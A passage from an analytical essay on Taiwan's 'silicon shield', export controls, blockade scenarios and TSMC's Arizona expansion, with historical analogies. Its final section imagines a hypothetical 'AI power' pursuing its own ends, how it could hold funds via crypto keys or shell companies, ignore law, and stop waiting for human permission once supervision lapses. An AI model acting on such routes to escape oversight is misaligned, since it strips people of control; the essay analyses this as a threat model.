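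These inputs would run out at different times. The machines are already in Taiwan, and an occupier could keep making existing designs without new software. Chemicals and spare parts would run out much sooner. The occupier would also need TSMC's engineers, some of whom would flee or refuse to help, as Brooks's argument about skilled workers suggests. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that even factories that survived the fighting would almost certainly lose access to the foreign suppliers they need.

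ASML and TSMC can also shut the machines down remotely, Bloomberg News reported in May 2024. The security scholar Jared McKinney (2024) argues in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that China could cut the fifteen undersea cables connecting Taiwan to the internet before it invaded. The shutdown command might then never arrive, because Taiwan's satellite links are limited and easy to jam.

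McKinney also doubts that the factories would stay useless. He thinks Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution, as they did, to many people's surprise, with an older generation of chip-printing machines. This seems right for Taiwan's older factories, since Chinese companies already run similar equipment. Restarting the leading-edge factories would probably take years, because no Chinese company has run extreme ultraviolet machines in mass production. Japan restored most of the East Indies' oil output within a year of capturing the fields, but it had thousands of oil workers to send.

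### Does the whole production chain deter war?

The political scientists Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten believe that Taiwan's protection comes from its dependence on foreign suppliers. They tested a general version of this idea in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026). A global value chain is a production process that crosses several borders. An invader can capture the last factory in the chain but not the foreign firms that supply it, so Pham and Scholten expected this kind of trade to discourage war more than other trade does. An earlier conference paper, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), proposed looking at how much traded goods depend on foreign inputs, as well as how much countries trade.

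Pham and Scholten compared international crises to see which escalated. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which involves recording which conditions were present in each case and looking for combinations that regularly accompany a particular outcome. This can show that a condition matters only alongside others, which an average over all cases might hide. They concluded that global value chains promote peace on the whole, and that moving production home can unintentionally weaken it.

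The result supports the theory but does not prove that it applies to Taiwan. The cases are crises that had already begun, so they show more about whether dependence keeps a dispute from escalating than about whether it prevents one. Countries with closely connected industries may also have other reasons to avoid fighting, such as common allies. No past crisis closely resembles a threat to invade Taiwan, which makes nine tenths of the world's leading-edge chips.

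In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) apply the theory to Taiwan and propose replacing the silicon shield with a "silicon testudo", named after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. They argue that if TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, its factories would encourage an invasion, because China could seize them and move straight to the technological frontier. This usefully corrects the idea that a weak state becomes safer by controlling more of its own production.

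The argument that China could not run captured factories weakens one reason to invade, but it does less to deter an invasion made for other reasons. If China wanted Taiwan for other reasons, capturing factories it could not run would leave it no worse off, except that it would lose the chips it now buys. It might even gain if the factories were ruined. Pham and Scholten report that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 percent. If TSMC's factories stopped, American companies would lose most of their supply of new AI chips, while China could continue making its own inferior ones. China could therefore have a reason to seize even ruined factories, as with the mine in the earlier example, because doing so would deny a supply to its rival. China would suffer greatly to gain that advantage, but the advantage would matter most to a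 government that already expected a long conflict with the United States.

### The proposal to destroy the factories

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. They thought China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris therefore looked for a punishment that would follow even a successful invasion.

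Only 6 percent of the chips used in China in 2020 were made there. McKinney and Harris reasoned that losing TSMC would paralyse China's high-tech industries during a war and damage its economy for years, endangering the Communist Party, whose authority rests partly on growth. To make the threat believable, they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once an invasion was confirmed, and plans to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan could also prepare to fire missiles at chip factories in mainland China. They did not think any one of these punishments would be enough, and they wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese independence.

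McKinney and Harris cite Sweden's supposed threat to destroy its iron mines as a precedent. The precedent is weak because there is little evidence that such a threat influenced Germany. Their proposed threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants would be stronger in one respect. China could not buy replacements for ASML's best machines, so the damage would last much longer than it did at the oil refineries in the Dutch East Indies.

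But Taiwan would be threatening to destroy its most valuable industry, and Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. The country's security chief said in October 2022 that there was no need to blow up the factories, because China could not run them without ASML's parts. In May 2023 the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States "blow up TSMC". McKinney replied that Chinese propaganda had turned a proposal for Taiwan to act into an American plot. He also thought that telling China it could not run the factories came close to inviting it to try.

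*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, also objected that Taiwan would need chips to build missiles during the war and that a chip embargo on China would work better. The first objection matters only if the war lasts long enough for Taiwan to build many missiles. An embargo would spare the factories, but China could still hope for it to end.

McKinney came to favour shutting the machines down remotely. A remote shutdown avoids the risk of setting off explosives by accident, and the Dutch might be more willing to disable the machines than the Taiwanese would be to destroy their own factories. Taiwan's technology minister hinted in May 2024 that the government might accept this milder option. However, an occupier might later find a way to restart the machines.

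### What does Beijing want?

China claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips. Its reasons are mainly political, including nationalism and the Communist Party's standing at home, and they would remain if TSMC closed. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, told the New York Times that chips would neither make China invade nor stop it from invading (Taipei Times, 2023). A year earlier, he had described TSMC's importance to the Chinese economy as a deterrent.

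McKinney answers that China weighs the drawbacks of an invasion even though its aim is political. He argues that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, and that chips have become part of that calculation. McKinney and Harris add that an invasion would endanger Chinese leaders' other goals, including a plan to make China a "great modern socialist country" by 2049. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan back at once, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries.

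Mao's remark shows that a Chinese leader could postpone pursuing the claim to Taiwan, though his reason was political. The little evidence that connects chips with an invasion comes from outside the leadership and mostly counts against the idea that they deter one. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist who had worked for China's State Council, called for seizing TSMC to secure Chinese industry. McKinney accepts that such statements do not settle the matter, but they show that some influential people in China see the factories as worth seizing. SemiWiki, an industry website, reports that some commentators now think the chips increase the danger.

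The timing of Chinese pressure does not settle the question either. Chinese aircraft and ships have been much more active around Taiwan since 2020, when China's share of Taiwan's chip exports also began to fall. This is consistent with dependence having restrained China, but McKinney and Harris attribute Beijing's new assertiveness mainly to its stronger armed forces and to Taiwanese politics moving further from unification.

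### Less to lose under export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of the machines too. These restrictions weaken the deterrent because they leave China with less access to chips to lose in a war. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2022) warned that cutting China off completely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading". McKinney makes the same argument and adds that if China fails to develop substitutes, seizing Taiwan's industry may seem the only way to catch up. Copeland's theory would also suggest this, since a state that loses hope of buying what it needs has more reason to take it.

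China still has something to lose, because the controls don't cover most ordinary chips and the US government keeps changing the rules. Pham and Scholten note that it lifted restrictions on design software in July 2025, began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, case by case in January 2026, and later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it. Each sale of a chip made by TSMC gives China a little more reason to keep the factories running. It also helps China build the AI systems and weapons that the controls were meant to delay, which may reasonably matter more to people who expect a war soon. Pham and Scholten prefer narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them.

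### A blockade would leave the factories standing

China might use its navy or coast guard to cut Taiwan off instead of landing troops. In *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray-Zone Tactics Against Taiwan*, the political scientist Philip Hsu (2026) considers a blockade, a quarantine or the sabotage of undersea cables more likely in the near future than an invasion. In recent exercises, Chinese forces have practised surrounding the island more than landing on it. An invasion is also harder to coordinate, and recent purges have removed many of the senior officers who would have to organise it.

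Taiwan is less ready for a blockade than for an invasion. It has raised defence spending to 3.32 percent of GDP, mostly to resist a landing, but it imports nearly all its fuel and cannot escort enough merchant ships. If China called the blockade a law enforcement operation and Taiwan's navy challenged it, other countries might blame Taiwan for escalating.

The silicon shield is weaker against a blockade than against an invasion. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost the world half as much as a war. China could end a blockade at any time with the factories intact, and it might let through chips bound for its own industry. A threat to destroy or disable the chipmaking machines would make little sense, because Taiwan would be ruining itself in response to ship inspections. But a long blockade would still stop the factories once they ran short of electricity and chemicals, and China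 would lose part of its chip supply along with everyone else.

Pham and Scholten reply that any disruption in Taiwan would spread through the chip industry and give other governments reason to act against China, for instance by withholding machines and software. That could deter a blockade, but only if those governments had made clear beforehand what would trigger the punishment and what would end it. They could easily disagree over a quarantine that began with a few customs inspections.

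### Would the United States fight for chips?

The United States has a strong interest in Taiwan's chip supply. Taiwan provides more than 90 percent of American imports of advanced logic chips, according to American agencies that Liu cites, and TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter and other weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that losing Taiwan's output would be "an economic apocalypse". Despite this interest, the United States has never promised to fight for Taiwan.

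Addison's comparison with Kuwait also fails once the fighting starts. Kuwait's oil was still underground when the coalition arrived, and crews put out the burning wells within months. A war over Taiwan could easily wreck the chip factories that the United States would be fighting to protect. The American need for chips is therefore a good reason to deter an invasion, but a much weaker reason to join the war after deterrence has failed.

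Dependence on Taiwan's chips could even give the United States a reason to come to terms with China after an invasion. In 2023, when someone raised the idea of destroying TSMC, Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that this would cost the world economy $2 trillion within a year. McKinney took her to mean that the United States would keep buying chips from occupied Taiwan and in effect "trade peace for semiconductors". Flournoy did not say so, but a president facing shortages after China had taken the island might well be tempted to do that.

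Some of Taiwan's supporters would rather not base its defence on chips. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth that works against Taiwan and argues that the United States has wanted to keep the island out of Communist control since the 1940s. If so, American protection might continue even if Taiwan lost its lead in chips, but that lead explains less of the protection Taiwan has had so far.

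American signals in 2026 were mixed. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said in 2025 that the United States was prepared to "fight and win" if deterrence failed. A year later he did not mention Taiwan on stage, and when asked about a proposed $14 billion arms sale to the island, he said the decision was the president's, according to Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean*. A summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in May produced no agreement on export controls.

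Taiwanese officials were telling American policymakers that "Taiwan is indispensable" while TSMC built more factories in the United States. In November, Lyle Goldstein's *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) urged Americans to resist this appeal. He argues that protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan could not justify a war with China, which has nuclear weapons and cares far more about the island than the United States does. He also fears that TSMC's investment could draw the United States into such a war, so he evidently thinks the chip industry might lead Washington to defend Taiwan.

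## How long does a state stay indispensable?

A country that depends on a weak state might protect it, but also has a reason to find a substitute. In 2026, while Taiwan was presenting itself as indispensable, Washington was pressing TSMC to build factories in Arizona so that the United States could one day do without the island.

In the earlier example of the unique component, a cutoff would cost the great power $1.5 trillion over three years, while keeping a replacement plant ready would cost it only $10 billion a year. Building early is worthwhile if the chance of a cutoff is more than about 1 in 150 a year. If the government puts the chance at 1 in 500, the expected loss is $3 billion a year, so it does nothing. If the supplier then threatens to stop selling and the government raises its estimate to 1 in 20, the expected loss becomes $75 billion a year, far more than the plant would cost.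 A third country's threat to blockade the supplier would have the same effect.

### King Cotton

Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told the US Senate in March 1858 that "cotton is king." He said no power on earth would dare to make war on it, and that England would "topple headlong" if the South supplied none for three years. The South produced about three quarters of the world's cotton, according to an essay in Ketagalan Media, and about four fifths of Britain's cotton imports.

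The southern states tested Hammond's claim in 1861, after seceding to form the Confederacy. Planters, merchants and local committees kept cotton off the ships, hoping that Britain would recognise the new country and break the Union's naval blockade. The Confederate government encouraged them but never passed an embargo law. The blockade was still weak that summer, so the South gave up sales that could have paid for weapons.

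The timing was poor because planters had already shipped two large crops, and at the end of 1861 British ports still held about 700,000 bales, enough for roughly fourteen weeks at the prewar rate. Merchants also had a lot of unsold cloth, so many mills would have cut production anyway. The worst shortage came only in 1862, and by then other growers had begun to respond. Britain's cotton imports, in millions of pounds by weight, were approximately as follows.

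| Year | From the United States | From India | From Egypt | From all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1,120 | 200 | 40 | 1,390 |
| 1862 | 10 | 390 | 60 | 520 |
| 1864 | 10 | 510 | 130 | 890 |
| 1866 | 520 | 620 | 120 | 1,380 |

Britain's cotton imports from outside the United States more than tripled in four years, but in 1864 it still had a third less cotton than before the American Civil War and paid about four times the price. Indian cotton had shorter fibres and more dirt than American cotton, so spinners had to adjust their machines. By the end of 1862 about half a million people in Lancashire and the neighbouring districts were living on poor relief or charity.

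The British cabinet considered proposing an armistice that autumn, which might have led to recognition of the Confederacy. In November it declined to join a French proposal for one. Ministers feared a war with the United States, and the Confederate army had just retreated from Maryland. The essay in Ketagalan Media also credits Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation with making support for the slaveholding South untenable. Neither Britain nor France ever recognised the Confederacy, which surrendered in 1865.

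Britain's substitute for southern cotton during the Civil War was expensive and inferior, and American growers had won back their share of the British market by the late 1870s. But the substitute only had to keep some of the mills running for longer than the Confederacy could fight. Hammond was right that Britain needed southern cotton, but he overestimated what the British government would do to get it.

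### Chilean nitrate

Chile permanently lost its market for natural nitrate, a source of nitrogen for fertiliser and explosives. It had gained a near monopoly by taking the nitrate fields of the Atacama Desert from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–83). In the decades before the First World War, a tax on nitrate exports brought in about half the government's revenue. The tax and the producers' repeated agreements to restrict output raised the price of nitrate, so anyone who found a substitute could expect to profit from it.

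In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that Chile's nitrate deposits might run out within decades and that wheat-eating countries would then go hungry unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air. In July 1909 Fritz Haber showed the German company BASF a small apparatus that made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at BASF took four years to scale it up to a factory, which opened at Oppau in September 1913. At first the plant could supply only a few percent of Germany's nitrogen.

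Germany was Chile's largest nitrate customer when the British navy cut off shipments in August 1914. The German army faced a shortage of explosives, so the government paid BASF to convert ammonia into nitric acid, and BASF was doing this on a large scale by May 1915. In May 1916 the company began building a much larger ammonia plant at Leuna, which started production within a year. By 1918 BASF's two ammonia plants made roughly as much nitrogen as Germany had once imported from Chile, though farmers still got far too little fertiliser.

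The rest of the world replaced Chilean nitrate more slowly. Chile exported about 2.7 million tonnes in 1913 and slightly more in 1929, but the total market had grown, and Chile's share of the world's nitrogen had dropped from more than half to about a quarter. Between 1929 and 1932, the Depression and a glut of synthetic nitrogen cut its nitrate exports by more than four fifths. Chile kept its market for almost twenty years after the first ammonia factory opened, although its largest customer had learned to do without Chilean nitrate during four years of war.

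### What sets the speed of substitution

Britain could find more cotton quickly because farmers in India and Egypt already knew how to grow it. Germany had to wait for an invention, but once one ammonia plant worked, BASF could build the next much faster. A great power may also conquer a substitute source, as Germany did when it captured the French ore fields and came to depend less on Swedish ore. None of these shortcuts is readily available for leading-edge chips.

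Money is probably the smallest obstacle for a great power. TSMC spent $167 billion on plant and equipment and $30 billion on research in five years, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Few companies could afford that, but it is less than 0.2 percent of American economic output over the same years.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips, build the factories and reach high output, and that "there are no shortcuts." Wei has an interest in discouraging competitors, but TSMC's own record in Arizona supports him. The company announced its first factory there in May 2020 and reached high-volume production at the end of 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips.

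Much of the necessary skill is tacit: people learn it by doing the work and can't easily write it down. Liao (2026) argues in *Chip competition is getting fierce* that TSMC's real advantage is its ability to combine customers' demands, machines, packaging and high yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) in one system. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) adds that more than 300 companies in Taiwan cover the whole process from design to testing. Even TSMC finds its skills hard to move abroad. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii* that Mii, the company's co-chief operating officer, spoke of a gap in managing talent for the expansion.

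Urgency can speed up the parts of replacing a supplier that depend on money and permits. After Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, Germany opened its first floating terminal for liquefied gas within the year, and Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2024. But Europe could buy gas from other suppliers. Strong demand for AI chips has led TSMC to bring forward production at its second Arizona factory only by months, from 2028 to the second half of 2027.

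Governments often feel this urgency before companies do. A chip designer that pays more for an American source bears the whole cost, while a cutoff would hurt the entire economy. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that American officials warned technology executives for years about the danger to Taiwan, but the companies mostly left their supply chains where they were. The US government then turned from persuasion and subsidies to tariffs.

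### TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC first committed $65 billion to Arizona and raised the figure to $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 Wei announced another $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists a planned total of twelve factories and packaging plants. The $265 billion is more than four times what TSMC intended to spend worldwide in 2026. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers.

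Construction is well behind the pledges. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 one Arizona factory was in production, the second was due to receive its equipment at the end of the year and the third in September 2027. Work on a fifth phase began in December. TSMC employed 3,500 people in the state, out of more than 80,000 worldwide, according to WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*.

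Taiwanese officials describe an "N-2" rule under which TSMC's factories abroad should stay about two chip generations behind its best ones at home, though the production dates fit the rule only roughly. When TSMC announced the extra $100 billion, the government said it would work to keep the most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

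| Generation | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 nanometres | 2020 | End of 2024 (4 nanometres) |
| 3 nanometres | End of 2022 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |
| 2 nanometres | End of 2025 | No firm date for Arizona |

When TSMC's second Arizona factory starts making 3-nanometre chips, the company's most advanced chips in volume production will still be from the 2-nanometre family, so Arizona will be one generation behind. It will not fall two behind until the next generation, A14, reaches volume production in 2028. TSMC has also applied for tax relief on a possible site in Texas that would make 2-nanometre chips from 2031. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* points out that this is six years after Taiwan started making them, and that TSMC has not committed to building there.

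A lag of two generations matters more in business than in an emergency. TSMC says A14 will use 25 to 30 percent less power than its 2-nanometre chips at the same speed. If the generation before brought a similar saving, a chip two generations old would use about twice as much power for the same work. That is a serious disadvantage for a data centre competing on cost, but a country cut off from Taiwan could still run most of its economy and weapons on such chips. The two-generation rule also protects Taiwan less if progress slows and new chips are little better than old ones.

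A country that replaces only one step of Taiwan's chip production still depends on Taiwan for the others. Jacobs reports that the first wafer of AI chips made for Nvidia in Arizona had to be sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into a finished processor. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona too.

### The agreement of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the United States agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion there, and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit to support further investment. Between $85 billion and $150 billion of the companies' investment was new, depending on how much of it TSMC had already promised. Newsmax reports that the total includes TSMC's existing $165 billion, while Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple,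 Nvidia* (2026) mentions only the $100 billion that TSMC pledged in 2025.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the deal to Taiwan's safety, telling CNBC that President Trump was "the key to protecting their country" and that the Taiwanese needed to make him happy, Newsmax reports. Seen this way, the investment is a concession like those in Golson's model, except that Taiwan makes it to its protector instead of the power it fears. It is also unusual because the factories, once running, reduce what Taiwan can offer next time.

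Lutnick wanted more than the agreement contained. In September 2025 he had proposed a 50–50 split in which the United States would make half the chips it needs, and Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree to it. By January he was talking about bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. The Stimson Center describes the aim as meeting 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of Trump's term, whereas Jacobs describes it as moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing. Taiwan could accept the first target if demand keeps growing, but the second, which it called "impossible", would take away two fifths of its chip industry.

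American chipmaking targets look unrealistic. In July Trump said the United States would hold half of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of his term, according to TVN24's *Rekordowa inwestycja w USA*. Jacobs reports that the projects under way should raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but that this would still give the country only about 10 percent of world output. The shift is larger for the most advanced chips. TSMC expected its original $165 billion plan, once completed, to put about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips in Arizona.

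### China's own chips

China has been trying to end its dependence too, and American export controls have given it more reason to hurry. In 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre processors for a Huawei phone, about five years after TSMC had started producing that generation in volume. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips. Engineers in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine by early 2025, but it had not made working chips by that December.

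China therefore needs Taiwan less each year for phones, weapons and ordinary computing. It still needs Taiwan for the best AI processors, as far as the United States lets it buy them. State money and recruitment may well shorten the time China needs to catch up, as the essay in Ketagalan Media predicts, but the machines and materials come from hundreds of specialised firms, and China has to replace many of them at once. The United States has an easier task because it only has to persuade TSMC and its suppliers to build somewhere else.

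### Does spreading the factories weaken the shield?

Many analysts think factories abroad make Taiwan less safe. *From Unconditional to Conditional* (Phillips, 2026) distinguishes TSMC's technological lead from Taiwan's geographic monopoly and finds that the monopoly is eroding even though the lead remains. The thesis expects a period of vulnerability from 2027 to 2030, as production spreads and American commitments weaken. But it overstates the earlier commitment by calling it unconditional, since the United States never promised to fight for Taiwan. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told the Wall Street Journal that the silicon shield was "fracturing", as Newsmax reports.

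The Stimson Center argues that the same investments could strengthen the shield because American and Taiwanese companies will work together more closely, both governments will have more money at stake, and the United States, in its rush to build AI, must keep buying most of its chips from the island for years. It concedes that Washington's pressure has damaged Taiwanese trust in the United States.

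This argument is convincing for the next few years and weaker after that. Shared investment ties the United States to TSMC, but not necessarily to Taiwan. If the Arizona factories could run and improve without the island, American customers would lose less from its capture. If they still needed Taiwanese research, engineers and packaging, an invasion would hurt them too, and the United States would have a reason to protect the island as well as the factories. TSMC's plans leave both outcomes possible, since it is building thirteen factories and packaging plants in Taiwan but describes the Arizona site as an independent cluster.

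The spread of chipmaking also reduces what China could gain by seizing Taiwan, because the United States would lose fewer advanced chips as more of them come from Arizona. But a Chinese government intent on cutting off those chips would have a reason to act before the American factories were ready. The danger may therefore be greater while the factories are being built than it was when production was concentrated in Taiwan, or than it will be once they are finished.

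### The supplier's dilemma

A supplier that refuses to share its technology gives its customers a reason to fund a rival. The US government, for example, has taken a 10 percent stake in Intel, Nvidia has also invested in the company, and Samsung is building two factories in Texas. But a supplier that shares its technology helps its customers learn to do without it, which is how SKF lost leverage when it built ball-bearing plants in its customers' countries.

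TSMC has tried to avoid both outcomes by building abroad while keeping control of the work. In October 2026 it was in talks to join Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas. Musk had said his own companies would run it. Wei replied that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC", according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*.

Price also affects how long a state stays indispensable. Wei told investors that TSMC does not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive such an increase. This restraint makes rivals less attractive, whereas Chile's export tax and cartels raised the price of nitrate and so rewarded anyone who could replace it. But restraint on price won't satisfy a government that fears losing the supply altogether, because it doesn't make Taiwan safer from attack.

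TSMC's interests may also differ from Taiwan's. By supplying American customers from Arizona, TSMC takes orders that might have gone to Intel or Samsung, so it can remain indispensable as a company while the island becomes less so. Taiwan's government can limit which technology leaves the island, but limits that are too strict may provoke tariffs and give American customers another reason to support TSMC's competitors.

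Taiwan also has to consider both America and China. According to Asianet Newsable, its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that the government planned to add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled exports, which would bring its rules on sales to China closer to American ones. That should please the American government, but it would also leave China with fewer Taiwanese chips to lose in a war.

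## What would AI powers still need from people?

An AI power is an AI system, or a group of them, that can hold resources and act for its own ends on the scale of a state. None exists yet. If one arose, people might hope for the kind of protection that Taiwan hopes for, because today's AI systems would stop working without human work. If people stopped supplying electricity and backup fuel, a data centre would shut down within days at most. It would lose processors over months if nobody replaced the broken ones, and fall behind over years if nobody made better chips.

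### Chips, electricity and repairs

Chip-making would probably be the hardest of these to take over, because an AI power, like China, would have to replace many specialised suppliers at once. In a modern chip factory, people rarely handle the wafers, which overhead vehicles carry from one machine to the next. Google says AI has also helped lay out several generations of its AI chips. But TSMC still relies on large numbers of engineers to keep the machines working and find out why chips fail.

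An AI power could live off its existing chips for a time, as Japan lived off its oil stocks. Meta reported in 2024 that it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors for 54 days, and that processors or their memory failed about 220 times in that period. If every failure had destroyed a processor, Meta would at that rate have lost about 9 percent of them in a year and half in seven or eight years. The true loss was probably smaller, since some faults need only a restart. Meta also said software handled nearly all the interruptions with little manual work, though technicians presumably still had to replace broken parts.

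AI powers couldn't go that long without electricity. A gas-fired power station may need only a few dozen staff, but many more people drill for the gas, repair the pipelines and power lines, and build new plants. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow by 9 percent between 2024 and 2034, about three times as fast as total employment. In 2024 AES, an American power company, introduced a robot that lifts solar panels into place, and said it could halve the time and cost of installing them. This heavy, repetitive work on open ground suits a robot much better than wiring a building does.

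### How much can robots do in factories?

Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, and had about 4.7 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a fixed set of movements, such as welding a car body, in a space engineers have arranged around them. The Japanese company Fanuc says its robots can assemble other robots for weeks with nobody present. People still design the production line, supply the parts and fix whatever breaks.

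Humanoid robots, which are meant to work in places built for people, are much less advanced. Figure, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over eleven months. This was a single task, and the count is the company's own. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's humanoid robot was not yet doing significant work in Tesla's factories. Hyundai announced the same month that it would start using humanoids to sort parts at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028, and to assemble components by 2030.

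An AI power would therefore need human manual labor for some time. It might not need much human skill, because an AI system could tell an untrained worker through a headset which cable to unplug. Individual workers would then be easier to replace with others, even while the power still needed many of them.

### Research and checking

AI companies have automated AI research much faster than physical work. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest of six levels of automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of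 it fully autonomously.

Anthropic produced these figures itself, using Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. If the models overrate similar models' work, the 26 percent figure is too high.

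OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened in over half of its successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, a figure that is also self-reported. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Without people, an AI power would have failed at many of the tasks that OpenAI counted as successes.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to unreleased results and to staff, and METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly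 as assistants, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

METR's study was more independent than the company's own reports, but outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public knowledge of this subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

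Some Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. This can be consistent with METR's estimate that progress had only doubled. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes half the time. Even if that 55 percent took no time, the job would take 45 percent as long as before. The slow steps limit how much faster the whole job can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the slow step at Anthropic by mid-2026.

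Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to a company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Leaving an agent idle costs little, so an employee may start several and answer them in turn. The figure therefore does not mean that people do 80 percent of the work. The study also found that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

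Anthropic has already automated much of its checking too. Software checks each action an agent tries to take before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 actions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people.

People check AI work partly because the models make mistakes and partly because companies want to stay in control. An AI power would also want mistakes caught, but it would have no reason of its own to wait for human permission. Some of the dependence on people that companies now measure would therefore disappear if people could no longer insist on supervision, even if the AI systems became no more capable.

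### Ownership and the human touch

An AI system also needs people to own things for it, though this obstacle may be easy to get around. It cannot own a building or sue a supplier in its own name, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. But anyone who has the key to a cryptocurrency account can spend the money in it, so an AI system can control funds without legally owning them. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American company, put software in charge of it and then withdraw. An AI power could also pay someone to sign documents. If it could defend what it held, it could ignore the law altogether, because legal ownership is useful only while courts and police can enforce it.

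People also value some goods because a person provides them. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the late 1990s, but spectators still pay to watch human players. This demand could last indefinitely, but it comes from other people, and an AI power might not share it. The AI power would profit from the demand only if people had something to pay with.

### Can people earn a living if AI does everything better?

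Even if AI systems surpassed people at every task, they might still gain by trading with people. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs him, because an hour spent typing would be an hour not spent making deals. Economists say the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning he gives up less than his employer does by spending an hour on it.

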